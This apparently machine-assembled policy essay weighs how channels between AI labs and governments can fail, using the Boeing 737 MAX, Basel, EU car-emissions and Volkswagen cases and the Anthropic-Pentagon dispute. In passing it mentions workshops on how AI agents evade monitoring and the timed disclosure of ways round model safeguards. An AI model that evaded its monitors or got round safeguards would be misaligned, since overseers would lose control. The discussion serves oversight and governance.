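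The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight. Much of its evidence concerns information that Boeing employees who represented the FAA did not pass on to the agency. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the rules did not require them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

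In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed, and did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

That looks more like concealment by Boeing than capture, since officials can't be lenient about a danger they don't know about. The better evidence for capture is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on another aircraft. In a survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% thought that outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this affected safety. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who acted as FAA representatives, 39% of those who replied had felt undue pressure.

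People also moved between the FAA and the industry it regulates. Ali Bahrami managed the FAA office responsible for large airliners, left in 2013 for a trade association that represents Boeing and other manufacturers, and came back in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. These moves make it harder for the public to be sure he was impartial, though they don't show that he favoured Boeing.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so it may be somewhat partisan. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the FAA's representatives enough independence, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

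### Would more distance have helped?

The safety record under delegation counts against ending it. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers often did more than 90% of the certification work. The House committee thinks this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the FAA would have done better alone. The FAA would have needed many more engineers, and would probably have hired a lot of them from Boeing.

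It seems more useful to require insiders to pass on bad news and to compare their work with someone else's. The Senate Commerce Committee pointed to continuing reports of undue pressure at Boeing and the inspector general's advice that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria before returning any powers. The FAA later tried something close to this. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the final safety certificates for some new aircraft in alternating weeks. FAA (2026) reports that the findings on production quality were comparable after eight months, so the FAA returned the job to Boeing in July.

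This is a good arrangement because it compares the trusted party's work with the regulator's own. But the final certificate mainly confirms that the factory built the aircraft to the approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so an aircraft with a dangerous MCAS would have passed in either week.

No government has let a frontier lab certify its own models on the state's behalf, but some of the same pressures exist. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* points out that AI companies have often paid their outside reviewers and have hired away reviewers' staff with better salaries and shares. A tester who hopes to join a lab has a reason not to antagonize it. Banning such moves would deprive governments of people who understand the technology. The article proposes more modest remedies, with companies paying into an independent fund for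 evaluators and lab employees on loan working under conflict-of-interest rules.

### What officials keep quiet

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the plane kept pushing its nose down. The directive didn't mention MCAS. In December 2018 the agency's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials let the aircraft keep flying because they judged that the directive would keep the risk low enough while Boeing rewrote the software. Passengers didn't know about the estimate when the Ethiopian Airlines flight took off three months later. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing in December 2019.

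The officials may have believed that the directive was enough. But once they had withheld the estimate, publishing it would also have exposed their decision to withhold it. The Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. It also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

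Government testers of AI models could end up in the same position. If they learn that a model is dangerous and accept a lab's promise to fix it, they will share the blame if the fix fails. Because the White House's testing framework is secret, outsiders would find this harder to notice.

Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a way round a model's safeguards before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. In software security, Google's Project Zero has a reasonable compromise. It generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI channel could do the same and let only someone outside it extend the deadline.

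### Who is left out

Banking shows how rules can follow the interests of those inside the channel. In 2004 the Basel Committee, then made up of central banks and supervisors from 13 rich countries, agreed on new rules for how much capital banks must hold against losses. The rules let large banks use their own risk models, which those banks had pressed for. In a trial by American regulators, the typical large bank could cut its required capital by about a quarter. Small banks couldn't afford such models, and poorer countries had no seat on the committee. China, India and Brazil joined only in 2009, after the financial crisis.

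People already make similar complaints about AI safety. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) summarises two discussions in which participants objected that a few frontier companies dominate the debate about which risks are acceptable. For many participants from poorer countries, safety is first about harms already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. In *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, Knight adds that most discussions of AI governance focus on American and Western European perspectives and exclude countries with fewer resources.

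A channel between rich governments and the largest labs might produce good rules on biological weapons but none on chatbots that give farmers bad advice. Those rules might also require tests that a large lab can easily afford but a start-up can't.

Opening the channel to everyone would not work for warnings, because 193 governments can't keep an unfixed flaw secret. But testing standards and definitions of an incident don't need to be secret, and outsiders can object to a draft without having been in the meeting. In the Basel case, American regulators published the results of their trial, and after small banks and some officials protested, the United States kept extra limits on how far large banks could cut their capital.

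### Talks in place of laws

European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, from about 186 in 1995. The European Commission held off proposing a law while the carmakers tried. In 2008 the average was about 154. The EU then set a legal limit of 130 grams for 2015, with fines, and the industry met it two years early, at least in laboratory tests.

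The carmakers' promise probably delayed a European law by several years. But it set a numerical target and a deadline, so nobody could deny that they had missed it, and their failure helped the Commission argue for a law. Governments might not have agreed on a law in 1998 anyway, in which case the promise caused very little delay.

The White House accord of September 2026 is harder to enforce. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it made self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of AI safety failures. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". It mentions future laws or regulations, and Dario Amodei said it was only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to treat the matter as settled. The deadlines the companies have since accepted include no measure of whether their models are getting safer. Legislators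 could set a date on which they will take up a bill unless the companies have met published targets.

### Sixteen months of explanations

Regular contact can also help a company that is cheating. In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than American law allowed. For more than a year, Volkswagen's engineers discussed the problem with federal and Californian regulators and blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 the company offered to recall about 500,000 cars and update their software. It did not say that the cars' existing software recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them.

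The talks gave Volkswagen time, but they did not stop the regulators from testing. California's engineers checked the recalled cars, found little improvement and kept investigating. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after the regulators had made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesels without a proper explanation. A regulator that had only a good relationship with the company would have had to accept the recall as a fix.

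Governments and labs can also use talks to buy time or collect intelligence. A workshop on how agents evade monitoring helps everyone who builds monitors, but it also shows each participant what the others' monitors miss. Suspicion alone can end a relationship, as it did for the American and Chinese weapons laboratories in the 1990s. A sensible precaution is to assume that a rival's intelligence service will learn everything said at a meeting, and to share only what would still be worth sharing if it did.

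### One lab, several governments in one

The governments that labs deal with are made up of agencies that may want different things. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two then fell out over how the military could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

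The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations against Anthropic, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco ruled one of them unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Four days later Anthropic signed the White House accord.

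An Anthropic engineer who tells the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI about a weakness may reasonably wonder whether the Pentagon will cite it in the next court case. CAISI's staff can promise discretion only on their own behalf.

It would be better to limit what any agency may do with a safety warning, whoever receives it first, than to stop agencies from passing information to each other. The warning about the Medicare breach already took too long to reach Australian ministers. Having relationships with several agencies also helps contact on safety survive a dispute with one of them. If Anthropic had dealt with the American government only through the Pentagon, their quarrel might have ended that contact too.

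### How to tell whether a channel works

Most of these harms are hard for participants to see, because everyone is polite and the meetings go well. Organisers could keep a few simple records to check whether the channel is working.

| Test | What to record | How a poor channel could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| How long does notice take? | When the lab first logged the problem, and when a named contact received the notice | Start the clock when the investigation ends |
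| Does bad news arrive before it is public? | For every incident that became public, whether the channel carried it first | Count only the incidents that members reported |
| Does the information change decisions? | What recipients planned before a notice, and what they did afterwards | Take credit for what recipients would have done anyway |
| Does contact survive a departure or a quarrel? | Replies to unannounced test messages | Send tests only in quiet months |
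| What can outsiders check? | The share of the channel's public claims that someone independent has confirmed | Make hardly any claims |

For the first test, organisers should publish how long the slowest notice took as well as the median. If nine notices take a day each and the tenth takes 90 days, the median is one day, but the tenth may have been the most important. Organisers should also record how serious each incident was, because a lab could improve its figures by sending prompt notices about trivial bugs.

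The second test can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody reports. Suppose labs report 12 incidents to the channel in a year, while journalists, victims and researchers independently find 10, including 4 of the labs' 12. The channel received 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If it received the same share of all incidents, there were about 30, and 12 of them are on neither list. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because a dramatic incident is more likely than a dull one to appear on both lists.

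Showing that information changed a decision is harder. The most convincing cases are those where the recipient gave something up, for example by delaying a scheduled release. For information that isn't urgent, organisers could adapt the FAA's alternating weeks by briefing half the members a month early and seeing whether they change their tests sooner than the rest.

The best time to test whether a channel survives political tension is the week after one government has imposed sanctions on another, though sending an unannounced message then takes some nerve. China's suspension of military talks with the United States in 2022 would count as a failure, even though the talks later resumed. A lab's replies should also not slow much when its usual contact person leaves.

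An auditor could read the whole log and publish totals for the whole channel, so that no lab looks worse for having been honest. Outsiders don't need to see the warnings. Tewari and Hickok note that no independent international body has the mandate or capacity to check whether companies and governments keep their voluntary commitments, so someone would have to appoint the auditor.

Attendance is easy to measure but can be misleading. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, even though the FAA had misunderstood the plane's most dangerous system.

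Imagine a channel between eight AI labs and five governments that meets four times a year. Over one year, members fill 50 of the 52 places at its meetings, and most say in a survey that they trust each other more than they did a year ago. During the same year, newspapers report six serious incidents that no member had reported through the channel beforehand. Labs send three notices, each at least a month after discovering the problem, and no recipient changes its plans because of them. Two contacts change jobs, and test messages to their old addresses go unanswered for three weeks. One government stops replying for two months after a dispute over chip exports, but attends the next meeting. The channel's annual report gives outsiders only the meeting dates and speakers' names to check.
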